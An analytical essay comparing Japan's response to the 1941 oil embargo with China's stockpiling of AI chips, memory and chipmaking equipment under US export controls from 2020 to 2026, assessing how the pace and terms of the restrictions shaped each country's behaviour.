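The oil left at the end of the second year of war would last about eleven days. Suzuki explained that if Japan waited until March to attack, it would run short by the middle of the second year and have to stop fighting. Japan still had more than a year's oil at wartime rates of use, but it needed that oil to seize more and to keep fighting until the captured fields recovered, so its last good moment to attack came many months before it would have run out.

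These forecasts deserve some suspicion because they were pessimistic about peace and optimistic about war, as one would expect if the planners were looking for a reason to act. They left out the navy's oil at its advanced bases. Aviation fuel, at 1.1 million tons, would have lasted two to three years. The planners also assumed that new ships could replace those lost, but by the end of the second year of war Japan was losing ships faster than it could build them.

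The Imperial Conference of 5 November set the attack for the beginning of December unless negotiations succeeded by midnight on 30 November. Suzuki told the conference that Japan could not maintain its position by making more synthetic oil, and that without action it would lose the strength to resist. The foreign ministry gave Nomura until 25 November to reach an agreement, then extended the deadline to the 29th. At the final conference on 1 December, Yoshimichi Hara, the president of the Privy Council, said that a long war would be extremely difficult because Japan could not store enough war materials. He consented anyway because he saw no alternative.

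### The steps, the sudden stop and the terms

Japan wanted the Indies before the United States cut off its oil. The Tokyo tribunal found that by the beginning of October 1940 the Japanese government had settled on a policy of occupying Singapore, Malaya and the Indies while trying to avoid war with the United States. The tribunal was judging men accused of planning aggression, so it had reason to look for early intentions. But Japan was also taking practical steps by then or soon after. The army ordered training for tropical operations in December 1940, and early in 1941 Admiral Yamamoto had his staff studying an attack on Pearl Harbor.

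*Shift of Emphasis in National Policy* instead stresses the cutoff, according to which Japan had no plan for fighting the United States, Britain and the Netherlands together until the freeze "virtually forced" it to make one. This account suits the Japanese side, which could use it to present the war as imposed by others. But it agrees with the tribunal that before the freeze, Japan hoped to expand without fighting the United States. Within about three weeks of the freeze, the army and navy had agreed on a plan that began with an attack on American territory.

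The gradual steps mattered mostly because they let Japan keep buying American oil. Japan fought partly on fuel it had bought from the United States during the year of limits, and without that fuel its fleet could not have sailed as far or for as long. The steps do not seem to have calmed Japan or led it to bargain earlier. Japan made its serious offers after the sudden stop.

On 14 October 1941 Konoye urged Tojo to avoid war by making a major concession, yielding for a time over the troops in China, and Tojo refused. Japan's final offer, on 20 November, proposed a partial settlement. Japan would move its troops out of southern Indochina, and the United States would sell it oil and stop obstructing a peace in China on Japan's terms. Secretary of State Cordell Hull thought accepting would be close to surrender.

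Stark and the army's war planners wanted to answer with a temporary agreement that would buy time. Officials drafted one, but China protested sharply and Winston Churchill supported the Chinese. The United States dropped the idea and, in a note of 26 November, asked Japan to withdraw completely from China and Indochina. At the conference on 1 December, Hara asked whether "China" included Manchuria, which Japan had controlled for a decade. The foreign minister said he was not sure but believed so, and Japan went to war without finding out.

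The terms did more than the pace to cause the war. If the United States had offered some oil in return for only a halt to further expansion, Japan could have kept its army in China, and its leaders could no longer have argued that waiting meant collapse. War might have come anyway, but a delay of a few months could have mattered. Germany's slower advance in Russia had already made some in Tokyo hesitate, and the Soviet army was driving the Germans back from Moscow when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. By spring the Philippines would also have been better defended. If officials had applied the cap on oil exports that Roosevelt approved, instead of blocking Japan's payments for oil, Japan's stock would have run down more slowly and the case for attacking in December would have been weaker.

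Historians disagree about why the two countries came into conflict. *To Have and Have Not* (Marshall 1995) surveys the rival explanations. Paul Schroeder, summing up the view of the 1950s, wrote that the war plainly came about over China, and many later historians agreed. Others stress Hull's attachment to the principles of international law, or Roosevelt's need to look tough on Japan to unite the country against Germany. Marshall thinks the United States was defending its own access to the rubber, tin and other materials of South-East Asia.

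If the quarrel between Japan and the United States was over China, milder terms might have avoided war. If it was over control of South-East Asia, the United States could have offered little without giving up what it cared about most, and slower pressure would only have postponed the war.

The dispute over the embargo is narrower. The documents show that Roosevelt approved a cap, but it is harder to tell whether he came to want a full embargo or found one in place and thought it too awkward to reverse. Either way, Japan had to plan around the oil that arrived. A coalition that means to leave its target a reduced supply has to make sure that its licensing officers let that supply through.

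### Preparing for a blockade that had not yet come

In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder shows that fear of future sanctions had been shaping the policies of Germany, Italy and Japan for years. Leaders in the 1920s and 1930s remembered the Allied blockade of the First World War and believed such measures could be deadly. Governments that meant to overturn existing borders expected to face sanctions. They built industries to replace imports, as Germany did, and aimed their conquests at places that could supply food and fuel. They also planned to win quickly, before a blockade could take effect.

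Japanese leaders were arguing for expansion before the United States had restricted any oil. In March 1940 Kuniaki Koiso, a general who was then minister for overseas affairs, told a committee of Japan's parliament that the country should expand into the Pacific islands to become economically independent of the United States. By then the United States had ended its commercial treaty with Japan, so Japanese leaders knew that restrictions were possible.

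This is a stronger warning about phased denial than the events of 1941. A target may start preparing to take what it needs as soon as it expects to lose supply, and each announced step confirms that it was right to prepare. But governments that planned no conquests had much less reason to fear sanctions. In Mulder's cases, ambition for conquest and fear of sanctions reinforced each other, so it is hard to say what fear alone would have done.

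### Oil fields and chip factories

Japan's plan made some sense because captured oil fields could produce oil, and for a while they did. According to Financial History, by August 1943 tankers were carrying about 1.75 million barrels a month from the south to Japan. That is nearly 3 million tons a year, slightly more than Suzuki's forecast for the second year. But Japan could not protect the shipping route, and American submarines cut the shipments to 300,000 barrels a month by October 1944. A captured chip factory, cut off from foreign servicing, would fail much sooner.

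Japan had also been fighting in China for four years when it lost its oil. Giving way meant admitting that the war had been for nothing, and the army, which would have had to admit this, held a veto over the government. Hara said on 1 December that further concessions would undo even what Japan had won in its war with China in 1894. A government with no army fighting abroad can accept inspection of its data centres with much less damage to its pride.

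The most important difference between oil and chips is how a shrinking stock affects a country's ability to fight. Japan's warships, aircraft and tankers all burned the oil it was running out of, so each week of talks reduced its ability to wage war. Accelerators don't run down in this way, and most of a modern army can fight without new ones. A state cut off from chips may fear what its rivals will be able to do in three years, but it doesn't face a particular month by which its fleet will be unable to sail. Japan also faced an enemy without nuclear weapons and could imagine a short war. Its planners never expected to defeat the United States outright, but hoped to take the south, fortify it and negotiate a favourable peace.

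## How China built its chip stockpiles, 2020–2025

Chinese companies bought more than half of their stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last four weeks before American controls on it took effect. Faster controls would have stopped those purchases but done much less to limit the rest of China's stockpile. Huawei obtained nearly three million logic dies from TSMC through shell companies, although American rules had required a licence for such sales since 2020. Chinese internet companies bought about a million accelerators that Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits.

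### Five rounds of tightening

The United States tightened its controls on chips for China in five main rounds between 2020 and 2025.

| Round | Announced | In force | Still legal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made abroad for Huawei | 15 May 2020 | Same day, but chips already in production could ship until 14 September | Chips that used no Huawei technology |
| First controls on all of China | 7 October 2022 | Machines the same day, chips on 21 October | Nvidia's A800 and H800 |
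| Tighter chip limits | 17 October 2023 | 23 October for the most powerful data-centre chips, 17 November for the rest | Nvidia's H20 |
| HBM | 2 December 2024 | 31 December | Memory already attached to accelerators such as the H20 |
| H20 licence requirement | 9 April 2025, in a notice to Nvidia | Same day | Licensed H20 sales from August |

Huawei had been on the Entity List, the American government's trade blacklist, since May 2019, but foreign factories could still make its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments to General Prohibition Three* (2020) restricted much of this production. Foreign factories that used certain American equipment or software now needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips it had designed.

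The four-month grace period was the longest of the five, but it was of little use to Huawei because it covered only chips that factories had already started making. The HBM rule of 2024 had no such condition, so until the deadline a seller could ship any stack it had. In August 2020, before the grace period ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) amended the Huawei rule again and withdrew a temporary general licence.

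The Bureau of Industry and Security moved faster in October 2022, applying its controls on chipmaking machines at once and those on chips two weeks later (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). It skipped the usual consultation on the machine controls because it considered the matter urgent. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau wrote that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire machines for advanced chipmaking and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

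The 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips that had slower links. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls.

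The October 2023 rules covered both chips and were due to take effect on 17 November. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, the rules dropped the test of link speed, kept the limit on processing power and added one on performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia's chips for 2024. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) cites a report that Nvidia was trying to deliver some of them before the rules took effect.

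Nvidia (2023) listed seven chips that the new rule covered. On 23 October, US officials told the company that the rule applied immediately to five of them, according to a filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*. This cut the notice for those five chips from 31 days to six. Nvidia's finance chief expected little near-term effect on results because worldwide demand was so strong, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

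The December 2024 HBM rule gave more notice for some foreign goods than for American ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security had singled out 16 Chinese companies for the strictest treatment. According to its slides on the rule, American goods for these companies needed a licence from 2 December, but foreign-made goods that the United States had just brought under its authority did not need one until 31 December.

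The fifth round came without notice. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits, with modest processing power but fast memory. IFP rates it as poor at training AI models but 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference (running a trained model). By April 2025, China had about a million H20s, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered 1.3 million more for $16 billion. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

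Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July. Washington then decided to allow sales again. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to do this to get China to restart its rare earth exports (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). The government granted some licences in August, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20 sales under them, or about 5,000 chips at the price implied by the $16 billion order.

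In November 2025, Washington also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by those on it, according to AI Frontiers. A listed company can therefore keep buying controlled goods through its subsidiaries during that year.

### Seven, eleven or thirteen million stacks

Estimates of how many HBM stacks Chinese companies bought range from 7 million to 13 million, mostly because they cover different sales. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis give three figures, each of which includes the one before. Samsung sold China 7 million stacks between the rule's announcement and its compliance date. Samsung's direct sales to China total 11.4 million. Sales by other suppliers and through other routes bring the total to 13 million.

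AI Frontiers also reaches 13 million, but by adding the 6 million stacks it traces to Samsung before the rule to the final month's 7 million. That would make Samsung the source of the whole stock. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold only 4.4 million directly before the final month and that 1.6 million came by other routes. These also total 6 million, so AI Frontiers probably credited Samsung with both amounts. It cites SemiAnalysis elsewhere in the same article, so the matching totals are probably one estimate reported twice.

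The 13 million figure is the best guide to how many accelerators China could build, and the 7 million figure is the best guide to how many stacks it gained from the grace period. Both need some caution. Patel and colleagues place the 7 million in the one-month gap, but they also write that Samsung exported as much as it could over the whole quarter. If some of those stacks left in October or November, the months of warning account for more of the stockpile and the grace period for less. The 1.6 million stacks that came by other routes may include some smuggled in after the rule took effect.

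Samsung had so much to sell because it had failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers. Nvidia had less to spare for Chinese buyers in 2023 because other customers were waiting for its chips.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main accelerator in 2025, uses eight stacks of HBM. The last column of the table assumes that 30% of finished accelerators fail, the rate AI Frontiers uses in its forecast of Chinese production for 2026.

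| Memory counted | Stacks | 910Cs at eight stacks each | 910Cs if 30% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's sales in the final month | 7.0 million | 875,000 | 610,000 |
| All of Samsung's direct sales | 11.4 million | 1,425,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All sources | 13.0 million | 1,625,000 | 1,140,000 |

Patel and colleagues and AI Frontiers both estimate that the stockpile could equip 1.6 million accelerators, assuming no failures. IFP wrote in April 2025 that Huawei might have enough components for only about a million 910Cs. Packaging failures could explain much of the difference. The 7 million stacks bought in the final month could equip 875,000 accelerators if every stack worked, more than the 805,000 Ascend accelerators that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in all of 2025.

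The memory was also cheap. AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks at over $1 billion, roughly the price of 80,000 H20s. A buyer with a few weeks and a limited budget gets much more from components its own factories can assemble than from finished accelerators, provided it has the dies to go with them.

### The dies from TSMC

Huawei had the dies because TSMC had made more than 2.9 million of them for Huawei's Ascend accelerators despite the 2020 rule. Patel and colleagues call this a violation of export controls. IFP says that Huawei bought over two million dies through shell companies and that TSMC made over three million for all Chinese AI efforts, only some of them in breach of the rules. Both are compatible with the first figure. The 2.9 million figure is the best for Huawei's dies because it is more recent and counts only Ascend dies, but it too is SemiAnalysis's own estimate.

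A 910C contains two of these dies, so 2.9 million could make 1.45 million accelerators, which would need 11.6 million stacks of memory. China's 13 million stacks were slightly more than enough. If the HBM rule had taken effect on the day the Bureau announced it, China would have had about 6 million stacks, enough for 750,000 accelerators and 1.5 million dies. Nearly half of TSMC's dies would have lacked foreign memory. In practice the waste would have been smaller, because Huawei had already put some of the dies in the simpler 910B, which needs only one.

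Chinese firms' lawful memory purchases made the dies that Huawei obtained unlawfully more valuable. In early 2025 the US government responded to the shell companies with a rule requiring chip factories to check their customers more carefully, and IFP reports that TSMC faced a $1 billion fine. Neither measure affects the dies that Huawei already had.

### Machines bought between one country's rule and the next

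Chinese chipmakers had more time to stockpile chipmaking equipment than memory chips because the United States and its allies did not act together. Washington usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its equipment rules on the understanding that their governments have their own controls. Patel and colleagues find that matching controls often arrive six months later or never. In the meantime, Chinese companies order years' worth of equipment and pay extra for quick delivery. China accounts for well over 40% of revenue at many key suppliers.

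Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27% more than the year before. In two years it went from buying almost none to being the world's fourth-largest buyer. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List. According to an analysis cited in AI Frontiers, CXMT probably has enough equipment to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through 2026 or 2027.

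These figures are harder to interpret than the count of HBM stacks. Chipmakers buy machines to expand as well as to stockpile, and Huawei would have spent part of its $7.3 billion even without any fear of controls. Some of the equipment was also never subject to a deadline. The Dutch government still allows ASML to sell China an older lithography machine, the NXT:1980, which can make 7-nanometre-class chips, though slowly and with more defects.

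The machines changed which component was scarce. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that manufactures for Huawei, to make more than enough logic dies soon, leaving memory as the limit. They estimated that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies with less than half of its advanced capacity.

### Which purchases depended on pace

Chinese companies built these stockpiles by buying chips before restrictions took effect (front-loading), by evading the rules, or by buying products that sellers had redesigned to comply with the rules. Only front-loading results directly from gradual denial.

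| Stock | Quantity | How China obtained it | Would immediate effect have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung HBM, final month | 7 million stacks | Purchase during the grace period | Yes |
| Samsung HBM, earlier | 4.4 million stacks | Purchase, partly on advance warning | Only with an earlier rule |
| Other HBM | 1.6 million stacks | Other suppliers and routes | In part |
| Ascend dies from TSMC | Over 2.9 million | Shell companies | No |
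| H20 accelerators | About 1 million by April 2025 | Purchase of a chip designed to fit the limits | No, only with lower limits |
| Foreign chipmaking machines | Years of supply for CXMT | Purchase, much of it before allies acted | Only if allies had acted the same day |

Some of the memory is hard to classify as legally or illegally acquired. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sold the stacks to Chinese companies that passed them on to Huawei. The December rule did not yet forbid Samsung's sales, but Huawei was already on the Entity List, so the transfers to Huawei may have been unlawful.

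Redesigned chips gave China at least as much computing power for inference as the memory stockpile did. A million H20s match about 1.2 million H100s. IFP puts the 910C at about 60% of an H100, so the 1.6 million 910Cs that the whole memory stockpile could equip would match about a million H100s. The H20 would compare less favourably in training.

The April 2025 cutoff shows how much a rule without notice can block. The 1.3 million H20s on order would have had the inference capacity of 1.6 million H100s, about three times that of the accelerators China could equip with the final month's HBM. Nvidia may have delivered some of the H20s before 9 April, but a grace period like December 2024's would have given it another four weeks to ship the rest.

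### Rules that were partly out of date on arrival

Critics of the stepwise approach argue that each rule dealt with the last problem and left the next one open. The 2022 rule included a test of link speed, for example, but CSIS explains that sellers could understate the speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could change later. The same rule tried to keep China from making advanced logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below. Less than a year later, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made on older machines by printing each pattern in several passes.

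The 2023 rule removed the link-speed test and measured processing power more carefully, but the H20 was useful for its memory. The December 2024 rule did control high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only stacks sold separately, so Chinese companies could still buy HBM attached to an H20 for another three months. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited the same gap by attaching Samsung's HBM loosely to very simple chips, so that buyers in China could remove it. Patel and colleagues think this stopped in early 2025, after they reported it to the authorities.

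Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip to get round a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the H20 stayed legal until April 2025. IFP says researchers in the industry had known for almost a year that chips like it would matter for frontier AI, and that the government lacked the technical staff to notice. It also says DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s it could buy legally.

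This criticism is about the content of the rules as much as their timing. Even if the United States had imposed the 2022 rule overnight, the A800 and H800 would still have been legal. To block them, it would have had to ban a much wider class of chips from the start.

### The case for going step by step

Officials and some analysts have defended the stepwise approach by saying that allies had to agree. This explains the gaps in equipment controls fairly well. The Netherlands agreed to restrict its more advanced lithography machines in March 2023, five months after the American rule. If Washington had waited for the Dutch, more people would have known about the plan and it would probably have leaked. Because Washington acted alone, Chinese companies bought from Dutch and Japanese suppliers instead. Japan also lacks the legal power to restrict exports to named companies as widely as the United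 States does. CSIS adds that political turmoil made some allies difficult partners. South Korea's president, for example, declared martial law the day after the HBM rule came out.

The need for allies does not explain the last 29 days before the HBM rule took effect, because by then the Bureau had written the rule and claimed authority over Korean memory whether or not Seoul agreed. AI Frontiers accepts a trade-off between speed and allies' support but argues that speed should come first. The best argument for the delay is that foreign companies needed time to understand a complicated rule. The Bureau agreed in a 2023 reply to industry that longer notice helps companies comply. But that year it cut the notice for five Nvidia chips to six days by telling the company directly. Three companies make almost all the world's HBM, so officials could probably have done the same in 2024.

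The second defence is that the government meant the controls to be narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security told industry that it wanted to restrict military uses while leaving civilian trade alone, and to control only items that Chinese companies needed and could not make. American companies had a great deal to lose from broader controls. China was Intel's largest market in 2022, with about 27% of its revenue. But companies will design products that fall just below the limits of a narrow rule. The Bureau also acknowledged in 2024 that narrow controls tend to be more complicated than broad ones, which is one reason companies ask for time to comply.

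The technology was also changing. The Bureau issued its 2022 rule almost two months before ChatGPT's release, when inference mattered much less to frontier AI than it did by 2025. A one-time cutoff based on what officials knew in 2022 could easily have left out HBM. The Bureau said in 2023 that it would review its thresholds regularly for this reason. IFP, which criticises the delays, faced the same problem when it proposed a replacement rule. It suggested either a ban on every data-centre accelerator that comes with controlled memory, which would be harder to design around, or a limit on memory speed, which would be easier to update.

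Patel and colleagues severely criticise the gaps in the controls but still conclude that the controls held back Chinese production. They estimated that Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all its dies, but they expected it to make about 300,000.

Repeated rounds of controls have led Chinese buyers to stockpile before the next round is announced, an effect that defenders of gradual controls do not address. Patel and colleagues observe that the United States announces its controls on a schedule and that buyers can usually guess what the next ones will cover. CXMT, for example, bought years' worth of equipment to prepare for an Entity List designation that did not come. Some of the stock will therefore already be in China even if a new rule takes effect without notice.

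## How China behaved as the stockpiles ran down, 2025–2026

In 2026, while Huawei was using up the last of its foreign memory, the Chinese government kept out most of the Nvidia chips that Washington had agreed to sell. A government that believed its window was closing would probably have taken every chip on offer. Chinese companies acted more as if the window were closing. They bid up prices on the unofficial market, and in November they tried to reserve computing power abroad days before a new American rule restricted it. The government's behavior is better evidence of the risk of war than the companies' behavior, but its restraint may be smaller than it looks, because the chips it kept out were reportedly in Hong Kong, where it could still get them.

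### A shortage that arrived late

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. They estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Once the foreign HBM ran out, Huawei would depend on CXMT, which they thought could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. On that forecast, Huawei's output would fall by about two-thirds in 2026.

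Huawei's output of Ascend chips seems to have nearly doubled. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Epoch AI added up the number of chips that each source of memory could support.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
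| Ascend 910C | What remained of Samsung's HBM, plus stacks smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese firms CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

Patel and colleagues were nearly right about Chinese HBM, which by Epoch AI's figures is enough for 240,000 accelerators, but they expected the foreign stock to run out sooner than it did. At eight stacks each, 430,000 910Cs need about 3.4 million stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses up this supply during 2026.

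Patel and colleagues made a bigger mistake about the slower memory. They dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models, yet half of the accelerators in the table use it. Huawei put it in the 950PR, which is designed to read prompts, the task that depends least on memory speed. It saved its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which writes the answers. Patel and colleagues' doubts were still partly justified, since the 950PR moves data to and from memory at only 40% of the 950DT's speed. Unit counts therefore overstate Huawei's recovery.

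The 950PR was already in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, so Huawei must have designed it while still building the 910C from stockpiled foreign parts. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies because SMIC has more defects than TSMC, and each defect ruins less silicon on a smaller die. The stockpile supplied two years of accelerators and gave Huawei time to design a chip that didn't depend on it. This is the clearest case in the record of chip denial of a target adapting while its stockpile lasted.

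Without any foreign memory, the other sources in the table would still support 990,000 accelerators, more than Huawei made in 2025. An American official who relied on the 2025 forecast would have expected Chinese AI companies to be desperate by early 2026 and might have waited for concessions that China had no reason to make.

Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Its 1.5 million accelerators have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share is at most 6%, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates. The gap is probably wider in real use, because Nvidia's software makes better use of the hardware. The stockpile kept Huawei's production growing but did very little to stop China's relative decline.

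### Chips instead of memory

Beijing responded to the coming shortage in 2025 by bargaining. In trade talks it asked Washington to loosen the controls on HBM, which Huawei still had but was about to run short of. According to Patel and colleagues, it did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines. Its limits on rare earth exports gave it leverage, although the chip controls were only one cause of those limits, since the two countries were also fighting over tariffs.

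Washington offered finished accelerators. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and officials began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. An H200 contains HBM, but the memory comes attached to a chip that competes with Huawei's, which makes the offer much less attractive than memory sold on its own to a government that wants its own chip industry.

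By May, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

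By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters. The same story, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), says that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. It also cites an earlier report that Chinese officials would allow companies limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference. Beijing was therefore rationing American chips more than refusing them, letting them in for the work that Chinese chips do worst and reserving the rest of the market for Huawei and its domestic rivals.

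The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In the autumn of 2025, a server with eight H200s sold unofficially in China for about 2 million yuan, or about $38,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 63,000 chips. Even at half that price it would buy only 126,000, and Kessler's testimony suggests that few had arrived before the quarter began. Nvidia may not yet have recorded some of the chips as sold, other sellers may have brought some to Hong Kong, or Reuters' sources may be wrong about the number.

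Three people told Reuters that Beijing had not approved large shipments, so the evidence that it limited imports does not depend on the number of H200s. But that number affects how much computing power Beijing gave up. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so 600,000 of them would match about two-thirds of the computing power Huawei is making in 2026, and 60,000 would match about one-fifteenth.

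Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. If it lasts, Beijing will have missed much of its chance to buy.

### Three years of ASML machines

TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* (2026) says that CXMT and YMTC, two Chinese memory makers, have reportedly bought enough lithography machines from ASML to cover three years of expansion. Reports of a three-year buffer of chipmaking supplies refer to these purchases, which do not include the chemicals, spare parts and servicing that the machines need, or cover SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies. The two memory makers could still add production lines until about 2029 if ASML sold China nothing more.

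China is also building its own chipmaking machines. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reports that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna has begun mass production of immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, the type that SMIC uses for its most advanced chips. According to TNW, the Financial Times instead describes Yuliangsheng, which expects to produce 12 such machines by the end of 2026. TNW had earlier reported that Aishengna was absorbing Yuliangsheng's team, but nobody has explained how the two accounts fit together.

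Both accounts suggest that China has made progress but still depends on foreign suppliers. People familiar with Yuliangsheng's machine told the Financial Times that it uses lenses made by the German firm Zeiss, which says it sells them only to ASML. Fabs have bought Chinese machines for testing but still run production on ASML's. UBS analysts put Chinese lithography at about ASML's 2004 level, and Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan expects the machines to take several years to approach ASML's productivity.

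Lin also thinks American restrictions could speed this up. A chip factory loses money while it learns to use an unproven machine, so it will normally buy from ASML if it can. When it can't, it has to accept those losses, and the Chinese supplier gets the customer it needs in order to improve. Beijing's limits on H200 imports may work similarly for accelerators, by giving Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia.

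### The rule of November 2026

The United States eased and tightened its controls at the same time. In May 2026, the month Reuters reported the H200 approvals, Washington also moved against Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies suspended until 10 January 2027. A week after the extension took effect, the bureau filed its rule on remote access.

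Chinese companies had increasingly rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres because they could not import them. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop them from using these rentals to get around the limits on shipments. The licence requirement has a low threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives as 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation). That is roughly 750 H100s, counted across all data centres that work together as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent company.

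Companies had some warning, because Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported that officials might share a draft with industry as soon as September. The clearest sign of a rush came on 12 November, four days before the filing, when The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that a large Chinese cloud company had discussed reserving overseas capacity and that others had approached data-centre operators. Their immediate fear was that a spying scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would push Washington to act.

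They were right, but starting early probably gained them little. Memory bought in December 2024 stayed in China after the deadline, whereas rented computing power is useful only while the owner keeps providing it. The rule also covers existing customers, whose data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. At most, a Chinese company could run as much training as possible before then.

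The rule quickly disrupted companies' AI plans. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that Tencent expects its next models to take longer and that Alibaba may scale back its long-term data centre plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance. By 5 December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

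Overseas data centres supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to an estimate that Kok and colleagues cite. IFP had projected that this capacity would reach about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's entire production for that year, so the rule may deprive Chinese companies of more computing power than running out of stockpiled HBM would.

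### Patience, confidence or preparation

In 2026 Chinese leaders passed up much of their chance to import H200s, even though their own companies were short of chips. By late October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. By late November SMIC was working at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting over a year for the latest chips. If the leaders had believed that the next year or two would decide the AI race, they would have had good reason to import every H200 available and put them all into a few large training efforts. A government that thought it had only months left to catch up would not have made its best AI companies go without those chips.

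Several motives could explain the decision, and they differ in what they imply about conflict. Beijing may be patient, expecting the AI competition to last for decades and caring more about who makes the chips in 2035. It may be confident, perhaps too confident, that Huawei and SMIC will close the gap. Or it may have learned from the H20, which Washington banned without notice in April 2025, that relying on American chips gives Washington a way to hurt it. The last motive fits a government that wants to be safe from pressure, but it also fits one preparing for a confrontation and wanting to stop relying on American suppliers first.

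A government preparing for an early conflict would still want the H200s, though. Accelerators already installed would keep working after a break in supply, so the best time to import them is just before one. Declining them makes more sense if Beijing expects a break to be far off or hopes to avoid one.

The location of the chips weakens this argument. Nvidia has already shipped them to Hong Kong, which is Chinese territory, so Beijing could let them into the mainland quickly if relations collapsed. In the meantime, Huawei keeps its customers and Beijing keeps a reserve. No source says this was the plan, and Beijing could have built a much larger reserve by approving more purchases.

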